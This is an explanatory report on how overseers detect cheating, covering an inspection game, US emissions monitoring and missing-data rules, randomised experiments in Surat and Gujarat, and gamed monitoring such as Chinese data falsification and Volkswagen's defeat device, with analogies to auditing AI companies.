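Suppose a check costs the overseer $1 million and always catches cheating in time to prevent harm, while unchecked cheating does $20 million of harm. The company gains $10 million by cheating, but if caught it pays a $40 million penalty, for a net loss of $30 million. Each cell gives the overseer's result, then the company's, in millions of dollars.

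| | Company complies | Company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −1, −30 |
| Overseer does not check | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

If the overseer always checks, the company complies and the checks seem like a waste of money. But if the overseer then stops checking, the company cheats. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. The overseer checks 25% of the time, so the company gains nothing on average by cheating (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0). The company cheats 5% of the time, so the expected harm from not checking equals the cost of checking (0.05 × 20 = 1).

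If the penalty in this game doubles to $80 million, the overseer needs to check only 12.5% of the time, but the company still cheats 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, inspectors checked less when penalties rose, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. In the game, cheaper checks reduce cheating more reliably than higher penalties do. If a check cost $500,000, the company would cheat only 2.5% of the time.

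The overseer can do better by publicly committing to how often it will check. If it promises to check at random 26% of the time and the company believes it, cheating loses money on average, so the company complies. The overseer then spends $260,000 on average. Without the commitment, its checks and the harm together cost it $1 million. Avenhaus finds a similar benefit when an inspector credibly announces how strict a test will be. The promise has to be binding, because once the company complies, the overseer will be tempted to save money by skipping checks.

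Announcing the dates of checks lets a company behave well on those days and cheat on the others, much as some polluters emit more on days without monitoring. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI operators have removed people's data from their models, therefore assumes that neither the auditor nor the operator sees the other's choice in advance.

Even an unannounced check fails if the company can recognise it. Avenhaus discusses ticket inspections on public transport in Munich where, under the model, inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, this would be 5%. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, and in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual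 fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

The faster a company could hide a violation, the less notice the overseer can give. A company with two weeks' notice can switch a safety filter back on, so the overseer should send test requests without warning. That notice would not let the company change a chip seller's invoices or the copies of past replies held by the company's customers, so the overseer can announce checks of those records in advance. This gives the company time to prepare the right staff and documents.

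## Continuous emissions monitoring: how it works, what it changed and what it cost

Some plants control their pollution only on inspection days, a problem environmental regulators have addressed partly by measuring emissions continuously. A *continuous emissions monitoring system* (CEMS) is a set of instruments in a chimney, or stack, that measure pollution around the clock and record the readings automatically. US power plants have used these systems since the 1990s under detailed rules on accuracy and missing data. Two randomised experiments in India have tested whether the readings make plants pollute less.

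### Why sulphur trading needed hourly readings

Before continuous monitoring, regulators mostly relied on estimates and occasional tests. An engineer can estimate a coal plant's sulphur dioxide from the fuel it burns. For example, 100 tons of coal with 2% sulphur contain 2 tons of sulphur, which form about 4 tons of sulphur dioxide. But many plants have a scrubber, equipment that washes sulphur dioxide out of the gas, and the estimate will be too low if the scrubber removes less than the engineer assumes. In a stack test, people sample the gas directly, usually for a few hours on a date the plant knows in advance.

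These methods can be good enough to enforce a limit on concentration, because the regulator only needs to know whether a plant is above or below it. Trading, however, requires a reliable total of each plant's emissions. The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, gives power plants allowances that each permit one ton of sulphur dioxide, and plants can sell the ones they don't need. A plant that understated its emissions by 1,000 tons could sell 1,000 allowances that it should have kept. The buyers would emit another 1,000 tons, and total emissions would exceed the national cap even though every plant's accounts balanced.

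The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a similar reason in its guide to the monitoring rules, *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers*. Allowances have a consistent value only if each plant's emissions are determined accurately. The law therefore requires plants to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously, and most use continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS).

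### From the stack to the regulator

In a typical system, a probe draws gas from the stack and a tube carries it to an analyser, which measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in parts per million (ppm). The system has to sample, analyse and record at least once every 15 minutes. A flow meter measures how much gas is going up the stack, since a low concentration in a large flow can still add up to a lot of pollution. Software then combines the two:

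tons per hour = 8.3 × 10^−11 × concentration × flow

At a concentration of 400 ppm and a flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour, the plant emits about 2 tons an hour. Software called the data acquisition and handling system calculates this rate and the hourly averages, fills gaps in the data by a fixed rule and stores the results, so nobody has to copy figures by hand.

Instruments drift, so the plant tests them every day with gas of a known concentration. If a monitor with a range of 1,000 ppm reads a 900 ppm gas as 960 ppm, its error is 6% of the range. The limit is 5%, so the plant cannot use the monitor's readings until it passes a new test. In systems that draw gas out of the stack, the test gas enters at the tip of the probe, so the test also covers the tube and any filters. Similarly, test requests sent through ordinary customer accounts check an AI filter along with the systems that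 carry requests to it.

Every quarter, the plant also tests the analyser with gases at three different concentrations. The most demanding check is the *relative accuracy test audit*, which takes place once or twice a year. A test team brings its own equipment and measures the gas alongside the plant's monitor in at least nine runs. The result is:

relative accuracy = (|d| + c) / R × 100%

Here R is the team's average measurement, d is the average difference between the team's measurements and the monitor's, and c is an allowance for chance variation between runs. If the team measures 400 ppm on average, the monitor averages 388 ppm and c is 8, the relative accuracy is (12 + 8) / 400, or 5%. The limit for sulphur dioxide is 10%. A plant with a relative accuracy of 7.5% or lower can wait about a year for the next audit instead of six months.

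In this example, the difference of 12 is larger than the allowance for chance, so the monitor probably reads low. The plant must then multiply its later readings by 400/388, which raises them by about 3%. If a monitor reads high, the plant gets no corresponding reduction, so the owner has good reason to fix it.

Each quarter, the plant sends EPA its hourly data and test results electronically. EPA's software recalculates the totals and checks whether the plant ran the required tests and filled gaps in the data correctly. After each year ends, EPA compares each plant's total emissions with its allowances. A plant that emitted more than its allowances cover pays a fixed penalty for each excess ton, originally $2,000 and since adjusted for inflation, and must cover the excess from later allowances. These checks make cheating harder, but evidence of falsified readings in China and unreliable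 auditors in Gujarat suggests that they do not prevent it.

### What happens when readings are missing

If missing hours counted as zero, a plant could save money by switching its monitor off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* prevent this by requiring plants to fill the gaps with values that get higher as the monitor's record gets worse. For sulphur dioxide, the rule in section 75.33 works as follows:

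| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Concentration the plant must report for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
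| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The *maximum potential concentration* is the highest that the plant could plausibly produce, and depends largely on the sulphur in its fuel.

Suppose the monitor in the earlier example fails for 30 hours, and the hours on either side average 410 ppm. If the plant carried on as before, it emitted about 61 tons during the gap. The amount it has to report depends on the monitor's data availability, and it needs an allowance for every ton it reports. With availability of at least 95%, it uses the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, 520 ppm, and reports 78 tons. At 92% it uses the 95th percentile, 560 ppm, and reports 84 tons. At 85% it uses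 the highest reading from those hours, 700 ppm, and reports 105 tons. At 75% it uses the maximum potential concentration, 2,000 ppm, and reports 299 tons, nearly five times its true emissions.

Once a monitor has been in use long enough, availability covers the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, the equivalent of a full year. A monitor with a perfect record can be down for 438 hours, or about 18 days, before its availability falls below 95%. After about 73 days it falls below 80%. The software recalculates availability for every missing hour, so a failure becomes more expensive the longer it lasts.

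The owner therefore gains by repairing the monitor quickly or keeping a certified backup. The backup's readings count as if they came from the main monitor, so no values have to be substituted. The regulator doesn't have to find out whether a gap was accidental, since the plant reports the same value either way.

The rule is lenient about short gaps, so a plant could use one to hide a breakdown. If a scrubber fails for ten hours and the monitor is off for the same hours, a plant with a good record can report the average of two normal hours. It can't do this often without lowering its monitor's availability, but a regulator should look for gaps that coincide with equipment failures. Plants that can show their scrubber was working properly during a gap may use lower values than the bottom two rows of the table require.

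An overseer could adapt the rule to an AI company's logs. If filter decisions were missing for a few hours, the company might have to assume the filter performed as badly as in its worst recent test. If more than a fifth were missing, it would have to assume the filter had been off. Billing records would show how many decisions were missing, much as a plant's operating hours show how many readings are missing.

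### Sending readings to the regulator in Surat

Surat, a city of about 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat, has many textile plants that burn coal. Under the usual system, inspectors from the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, occasionally visit a plant and sample the gas in its stack. The limit is typically 150 milligrams of *particulate matter*, or fine dust, per cubic metre.

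In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested whether plants would pollute less if they also sent the board continuous readings. They randomly assigned 141 plants to install monitors early and 139 to install them late. By June 2019, 97% of the early plants with connection records were sending data and none of the late ones were.

Each week the board listed the five plants with the worst dust readings and the five that had sent the least data. A plant on either list received a text message and an email. If it stayed there, it got a letter in the second week and had to attend a meeting in the third. In the fourth week, an inspector came to take a sample by hand. If that sample was over the limit, the board issued a formal notice and could eventually close the plant.

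The researchers detected no fall in emissions. In samples taken by hand at the end, the early plants averaged about 20 milligrams less than the late ones, but the margin of error was about 56 milligrams. A second comparison, using logarithms to reduce the influence of a few very dirty plants, put the early plants about 5% higher, with a range from 14% lower to 28% higher. Trained observers who rated the darkness of the smoke from outside found no difference either.

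Average dust concentrations fell from 338 milligrams at the first survey to 185 at the last. Plants that sent no readings also became cleaner, so the decline at plants with monitors is not enough evidence to credit the monitors.

Greenstone and colleagues offer several explanations:

- **The readings could not support penalties.** Under Indian rules, only a sample taken by hand could do so. The board could use the monitors to decide where to send inspectors, but it lacked an established method for acting on the data.
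- **Late plants were installing monitors too.** By the final survey, 40% of them had a device, which might have made them more careful and hidden an effect.
- **The experiment may have been too small.** The sample was modest and the measurements were noisy.

The second explanation seems weak because only 8% of the late plants had calibrated their devices, so few could have learned much from them. The third is stronger. The researchers planned the study assuming a standard deviation of 85 milligrams between plants, but it was 211 at the end, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The board also didn't begin inspections, the most serious step in the scheme, until September 2018, three months before the final survey started, so plants had little time to respond.

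### The Surat emissions market

In 2019 the board tried a different approach, an emissions market. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it in a second randomised experiment. All 318 plants had to install monitors. The board placed 162 in the market and left the other 156 under the old rules, so the comparison measures the effect of the market, not of the monitors.

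The market worked like the US sulphur scheme on a smaller scale:

1. The board set a cap on the total dust from all the plants in the market, starting at 280 tons a month and falling to 170.
2. It issued permits for one kilogram each. Plants received 80% of them free, in proportion to the size of their equipment, and the board auctioned the rest.
3. Plants traded permits during a period of four to six weeks, and had one more week to trade after they knew their total emissions.
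4. A plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, out of a deposit that it had made in advance. Permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees at the weekly auctions, so buying them was much cheaper.

The board enforced this from the start. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. It had also failed to pay its deposit, so the board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms its permits didn't cover.

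Greenstone and colleagues report that, over ten periods, plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less dust than the comparison plants. Their estimates are differences in logarithms. In percentage terms, the lowest is a 16% reduction and the highest is 27%. Plants held enough permits at the end of the period in 99% of cases. Before the market, only 66% of the same plants had met the concentration limit.

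These two compliance rates measure different things, because a dirty plant can comply with the market rules by buying permits. The 99% rate also depends on extra permits that the board issued in December 2020, when plants that had closed during the pandemic were being charged for missing readings. Without those permits, the rate was 97%. The fall in emissions is better evidence that plants changed their behaviour.

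### How far the market's readings can be trusted

Like the US scheme, the market penalized plants for missing data. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes the rule in its online appendix. If a plant sent more than 95% of its data in a week, the market operator filled the gaps with the plant's average. If it sent between 80% and 95%, the operator used the plant's 75th percentile for the week, and below 80%, the 90th percentile. If a plant sent almost nothing, the operator counted 8.08 kilograms of emissions for every hour, or 1,357 kilograms for a full week. That is more than the 1,049 kilograms that the final cap allowed an average plant for a month.

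Plants in the market did send more data, while the comparison plants faced no such charge and caught up only later. This complicates the result because nobody knows what the plants emitted when their monitors sent no data. Greenstone and colleagues recalculated the effect under less favourable assumptions. If market plants emitted at the 80th percentile of their own emissions during the gaps, while comparison plants emitted at their average, the market still reduced emissions by about 17%. At the 90th percentile, the estimated fall was about 10% and could have been due to chance. The result therefore holds unless market plants emitted much more when they were not reporting.

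Plants in the market also had a financial reason to make their monitors read low, which the comparison plants lacked. The dust monitors in Surat don't measure dust directly. They produce a signal that software converts into a reading:

reading = m × signal + c

Technicians find m and c by comparing the signal with samples taken by hand. If they set both at half their correct values, every later reading will be half the true value, and the data will look normal. In a 2017 audit, the board found that when plants arranged their own calibration, the readings were consistently lower than earlier inspections had suggested. Independent calibration then showed much higher emissions.

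In the later experiments, readings agreed well with hand samples taken at the same time. This makes widespread tampering less likely. But the published comparison does not separate market plants from the others, so it can't show whether tampering explains part of the fall.

### Why one experiment worked and the other did not

| | Sending readings | Emissions market |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the new scheme | 141, with monitors connected to the board | 162, with monitors |
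| Comparison plants | 139, none sending readings | 156, with monitors but under the old rules |
| Result of a high reading | Warnings, then a possible inspection | The plant needs more permits or pays a fixed fine |
| Change in emissions | None detected | 20% to 30% lower |

The results most likely differed because readings had financial consequences in the market. In the first experiment, a plant could ignore the readings unless it was among the worst five for several weeks running. In the market, each extra kilogram cost money, and the board did not have to decide whether to punish anyone, because the rules fixed the fine in advance. Under the old system, the board could close a plant, but closures were costly to carry out, so it used them rarely and unpredictably.

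The small size of the first experiment is probably not the whole explanation. In the comparison using logarithms, its margin of error excluded a fall as large as the higher market estimates. Greenstone and colleagues also looked for an effect of monitors in 796 samples the board had taken at 197 plants during routine inspections, and again found none. The margin of error there included a fall of up to about 21%, so a modest effect remains possible.

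The market changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Plants faced automatic fines, could trade permits, and had to limit their total dust instead of its concentration. The cap also turned out stricter than the old rules, and the board tightened it when permits proved cheap. Fixed fines without trading might have reduced emissions just as much, though probably at a higher cost. None of these rules could have worked without monitors, because a few hand samples a year can't show how many kilograms a plant emitted in a month.

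India has also required monitors at large plants in 17 industries since 2014, but regulators mostly do not use the readings for enforcement. The Surat results suggest that requiring monitors alone will do little. A law that makes AI companies send logs to a regulator could have the same weakness if the regulator has no power to act on them. The comparison is imperfect, since a kilogram of dust is much easier to define and price than an AI failure.

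### What the monitors cost and who pays

The plants in Surat paid for their own monitors. In the first experiment, the most affordable dust sensors cost 200,000 to 300,000 rupees, or about $2,800 to $4,200. A complete system costs more, and Greenstone and colleagues put the annual cost per plant at about $5,000:

| Item | Rupees a year |
|---|---|
| Equipment (800,000 rupees spread over four years) | 200,000 |
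| Three calibration visits | 30,000 |
| Software licences and maintenance contracts | 60,000 |
| Spare parts, labour and other costs | 50,000 |
| **Total** | **340,000** |

Equipment is the largest item, and its cost depends on how long it lasts. The estimate assumes four years, which matches the experience of some plants in Surat, though manufacturers usually claim longer. At eight years, the total would fall to about $3,500.

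Monitoring costs these plants fairly little, less than 2% of what the average comparison plant spent on electricity. But figures in the market study imply that a plant spends roughly $10,000 a year running its filters and scrubbers, so monitoring would make up about a third of the combined cost of monitoring and running this equipment. That share excludes the price of the equipment itself, which most plants already had.

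The market recovered part of the expense. Greenstone and colleagues estimate from plants' bids for permits that the market cut the cost of reducing pollution by 11% for the same level of emissions, because plants that could reduce emissions cheaply made more of the reductions. Even with emissions 30% lower, the average plant would save $648 a year compared with the old rules, which reduces the net cost of monitoring to about $4,350. Extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would cost about $3.9 million a year. The researchers estimate that the longer lives resulting from cleaner air would be worth at least 25 times the cost. Their calculation has no separate item for the regulator's staff, who would be needed to run the auctions, check the calibrations and collect the fines.

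Power plants in the United States also pay for their own monitoring, and their systems generally cost considerably more than those in Surat, where a simple dust sensor was enough for most plants. The US plants need analysers for several gases, a flow meter, certified test gas and a team for the accuracy audits. Larger plants and those with very valuable allowances can afford this more easily.

The US rules also let some plants avoid the expense of a sulphur dioxide monitor where it would achieve little. A unit burning only pipeline natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur, can calculate its emissions by multiplying the heat content of its fuel by a standard emission rate. A unit burning 4,000 million British thermal units an hour would report 2.4 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour, compared with about 4,000 pounds for the coal plant in the earlier example. Even if the standard rate were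 wrong by half, the error would be just over a pound an hour.

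## How emissions readings and audits have been gamed

Rules on calibration and missing data make some kinds of cheating harder, but cheating is still possible at every step between the chimney and the regulator's decision. Plants can alter readings or shift their pollution to days when nobody measures it, and local officials can switch monitors off. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested, and auditors in Gujarat reported figures that suited their clients. People mostly discovered these problems by comparing the official record with a measurement that those under suspicion did not control.

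### Stack readings and satellites in China

China began requiring continuous monitors at certain high-emitting plants in 2007, and from the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. On 1 July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous areas, which the government calls key regions.

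Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the plants' readings against data from a NASA satellite instrument that measures sulphur dioxide in the air. The gas is short-lived, so a real cut at a large plant should soon appear in the satellite data. The researchers averaged the satellite readings within 35 kilometres of each plant. To limit interference from other plants, they used only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power capacity within that radius. They then estimated how much the plants' readings and the satellite readings each changed after the deadline, allowing for the season and, in the satellite data, the weather.

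| | Areas with the 200 mg limit | Key regions with the 50 mg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the plants' own readings | −32.5 log points (−28%) | −50.9 log points (−40%) |
| Change in the satellite readings | −20.8 log points (−19%) | +0.4 log points (about zero) |

(A log point is a hundredth of a unit on a natural-logarithm scale. For small changes it is nearly the same as a percentage.)

In the areas with the looser limit, the satellite readings fell less than the plants' readings, partly because the satellite also picks up gas from other sources. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the capacity in the circle around them, the two sets of readings in these areas fell by almost the same amount. In the key regions, the plants reported the largest cuts, but the satellite data showed none.

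The researchers tested several innocent explanations. The result held for more isolated plants, which counts against the possibility that other power plants nearby had polluted more. It was also similar without the winter months, so winter heating could not explain it. Monitors at nearby factories outside the power industry showed no rise that could have cancelled out the cuts. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the deadline had come a year later, they found no similar fall.

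One remaining explanation other than false data is that a plant moved production to boilers without monitors. Every reading would then be correct, but the plant's total would still be wrong. The gaps in the data are also suspicious. Once the deadline had passed, plants in key regions often reported much better compliance after a gap. These gaps lasted 19 days on average, and the plants may have used the time to repair their scrubbers or to adjust their monitors.

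The evidence is thin for the key regions, which supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants. With the margin of error, the fall in the plants' readings could be anywhere from about 4 to 98 log points. Cheating was also far from universal. Two years later, nearly half the plants in key regions were still reporting readings above the new limit, which is unlikely if they were all falsifying their data.

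At the time, the penalty for falsifying data was lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so operators who could not comply had a reason to falsify their data. Karplus and colleagues recommended making the penalty for falsification the higher of the two, putting monitors on every boiler, and recording every hour of operation.

China's government has mainly responded with prosecutions and tighter rules. The environment ministry was publicising cases of tampering by 2015 (Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment, *MEP investigates into environmental monitoring data fraud*, 2015). In 2023 it named six companies, including a Tianjin carpet maker suspected of tampering with its automatic monitoring data (Li, *Ministry names companies accused of falsifying pollution data*, 2023). A national regulation in force since 1 January 2026 requires companies to connect automatic monitors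 to the authorities' network and install video cameras at major monitoring points (Enviliance, *China Issues "Regulation on Ecological Environment Monitoring," Effective January 1, 2026*). In serious cases, the authorities can fine the individuals responsible and ban them from the industry (CGTN, 2026).

Officials also rely more on outside measurements. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the rate at which they found problems rose, which officials attribute to satellites, AI and large-scale data analysis. This suggests that inspectors are choosing their targets better, but a higher rate could also mean that more plants are breaking the rules, so it does not show whether falsification has become rarer. Repeating the satellite comparison with recent data would be a better test.

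### City air monitors before and after automation

Chinese cities also used to report their own air quality, and local officials had reason to make the readings look good. Between 2013 and 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations, according to a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a study presented in 2026.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the different days on which cities automated their monitoring to measure earlier under-reporting of pollution. Actual pollution has no reason to jump on the day a city changes its monitoring system, so a sudden jump in reported pollution suggests that the old figures were too low. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

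The estimated change in pollution readings after automation was positive in more than 70% of the cities, although only 33 of the increases were statistically significant on their own. The American Economic Association, which published the study, interprets this as widespread manipulation. New instruments could read higher than old ones for technical reasons, but that would not easily explain why Greenstone, He and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, so the false figures had probably led some of them to go without protection.

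Automation therefore seems to have worked well for monitoring city air. The power plants' monitors were also automatic, but they were on the premises of the companies whose emissions they measured.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

In the United States, EPA uses outdoor monitors to determine whether a county meets national air standards. A county that fails faces costly restrictions on its industry, and it can lose federal road money if it keeps failing. Many fine-dust monitors collect the dust on a filter, which a technician has to replace and send to a laboratory. To save money, EPA lets some sites measure only every third or sixth day. In 1993, EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 if it measured every day. EPA used to publish the measurement dates for the whole following year.

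Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so without gaming the air should be equally clean on both. Around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, the satellite readings were on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's dust level had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

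Zou also found no gap around sites where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. These were sites that measured every day, and more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Where a six-day monitor shut down permanently, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days it used to measure. This suggests that polluters had been cutting their emissions on those days, not shifting them to other days.

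Local governments probably played a part along with factories, because they know how close their county is to the limit and few factories would. They can issue air quality warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

More frequent measurement may help. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which could have been due to chance. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that, from 2014 to 2020, fine dust was about 9% higher when three-day sites were not measuring and about 4% higher when daily sites were not measuring. Its analysis of six-day sites, where Zou had found the clearest gap, was inconclusive.

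The inspectors also tested sites one by one. Of 423 sites that did not measure every day, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air on average when they were off, and only 17 had significantly better air. Among 609 sites that measured daily, 22 had worse air when off and 24 had better air, so there is no sign of a general pattern.

Zou's estimates are the more reliable of the two. Unlike Zou, the EPA Office of Inspector General did not adjust its national estimates for weather or season, and it did not exclude wildfires. Its pollution estimates also combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, possibly including the ones under examination. The estimates for days when a monitor was off may therefore differ partly because that monitor's reading was missing. The inspectors acknowledge several limitations and say their results do not show malicious behaviour at any specific site.

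In one alleged case of deliberate gaming, Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes in 2017, and a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep the recorded level down. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. A company with live readings doesn't need to know a monitoring schedule, and can game even a monitor that runs continuously.

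EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the inspectors' findings, but did not share those analyses with them. It still accepted both recommendations. In December 2024 it stopped publishing the schedule, which now goes only to those who need it. It also promised a tool by 30 January 2026 to screen for sites that may under-report.

Keeping measurement dates secret is a weak defence if they follow a fixed cycle, because anyone who sees a technician change the filter can work out the other dates. Random dates would be harder to predict but more expensive to staff. The spread of daily measurement has probably done more to reduce the problem. The share of fine-dust sites that measure only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

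### Monitors that stopped during pollution alerts

Daily monitors can still miss the worst days if someone switches them off. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A fine-dust monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. EPA investigated and blamed an equipment fault.

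In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) used local pollution alerts to test whether the same monitor tended to be off when the authorities expected bad air, rather than trying to settle what happened that week. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days, but on the day of an alert and the day before, that rate was about 29 percentage points lower, a drop of 33%.

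With only 21 alerts, this could have been a coincidence. To check, the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculated the change in the week around each one. Only 1.4% of these random sets of dates gave a change as large as the real one.

They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors for six pollutants and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. Each test had a 5% chance of flagging a monitor where nothing was wrong, so as many as 68 of these could be false alarms, and the locations are stronger evidence than the total. About 60% of the flagged monitors were in just 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of the 86 monitors tested around Phoenix. Very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia were flagged. Monitors were also more likely to be flagged in counties that had failed the air standards.

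EPA staff offered Mu and colleagues an innocent explanation: local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. The researchers answer that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared for. Whatever the motive, the recorded average leaves out some of the dirtiest days.

The rules make air monitoring easy to game. A monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its required days in each three-month period, and EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates the average. Local agencies explain each gap by choosing a code from a long list, and EPA rarely checks their choices. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The Inspector General estimates that the local agency submits about 446,000 data points for fine dust alone over the three years such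 an audit covers.

Mu and colleagues suggest filling each gap with an estimate based on other monitors within 20 miles, giving closer monitors more weight. EPA already fills gaps in power plants' data, using high substitute values. If one monitor 5 miles away reads 30 micrograms per cubic metre and another 10 miles away reads 18, the closer one counts twice as much, so the estimate is (2 × 30 + 18) / 3, or 26.

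At the flagged fine-dust monitors, these estimates exceeded 15 micrograms, the annual limit at the time, on 23% of the missing days. The method works fairly well where there are neighbouring monitors, but only 39% of the missing values had monitors close enough to estimate them from. EPA could also use such estimates to decide which gaps to investigate. Its staff tried a similar screening in 2022 and found that 79 of 1,343 fine-dust monitors were off more often on high-pollution days. But by June 2024 the agency had not made the screening part of its regular checks.

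### Software that recognised the test

A laboratory test for a car is even more predictable than a monitoring calendar. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, usually without anyone turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected these conditions from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software kept the pollution controls fully working during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

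Zou compares this with counties on the six-day schedule, where pollution also dropped below normal only while someone was measuring it. In both cases the readings were accurate, so recalibrating the instruments or sealing the records would not have helped.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. These results did not prove fraud, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

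The recall failed as a remedy because the company under suspicion had designed it and described its purpose. Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. Road tests vary more, so they are harder for software to detect, though a manufacturer can still tune a car to the range of speeds and temperatures that the rules allow. For an AI safety filter, the closest equivalent to a road test is a random sample of real user traffic.

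### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Regulators often leave measurement to private auditors, whom the company under inspection may choose and pay. China opened environmental testing to the market in 2015, partly so that local authorities would no longer be checking their own work. Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) describes how testing companies multiplied and competed on price, which made inventing data an attractive way to save money. In 2024 the environment ministry publicised two cases in which courts had punished both the people who controlled testing companies and the staff who took samples, analysed them and approved reports (Yang, 2024, *Agencies warned after data breach*).

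The 2026 regulation also requires testing companies to keep records showing how they produced each figure, according to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation*. Price competition continues, though. CGTN reports that a ministry official still described a market in which "bad money" drives out good.

An experiment in Gujarat changed auditors' incentives. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had evidently skipped samples.

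Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
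3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which looked plausible and attracted little attention. For dust, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings at plants under that system.

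The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them than for those that had hired them. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of dust readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

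Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across all pollutants. Average dust in the boiler chimneys, for example, fell from over 250 to under 200, against a limit of 150. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so the result does not depend on the auditors' figures.

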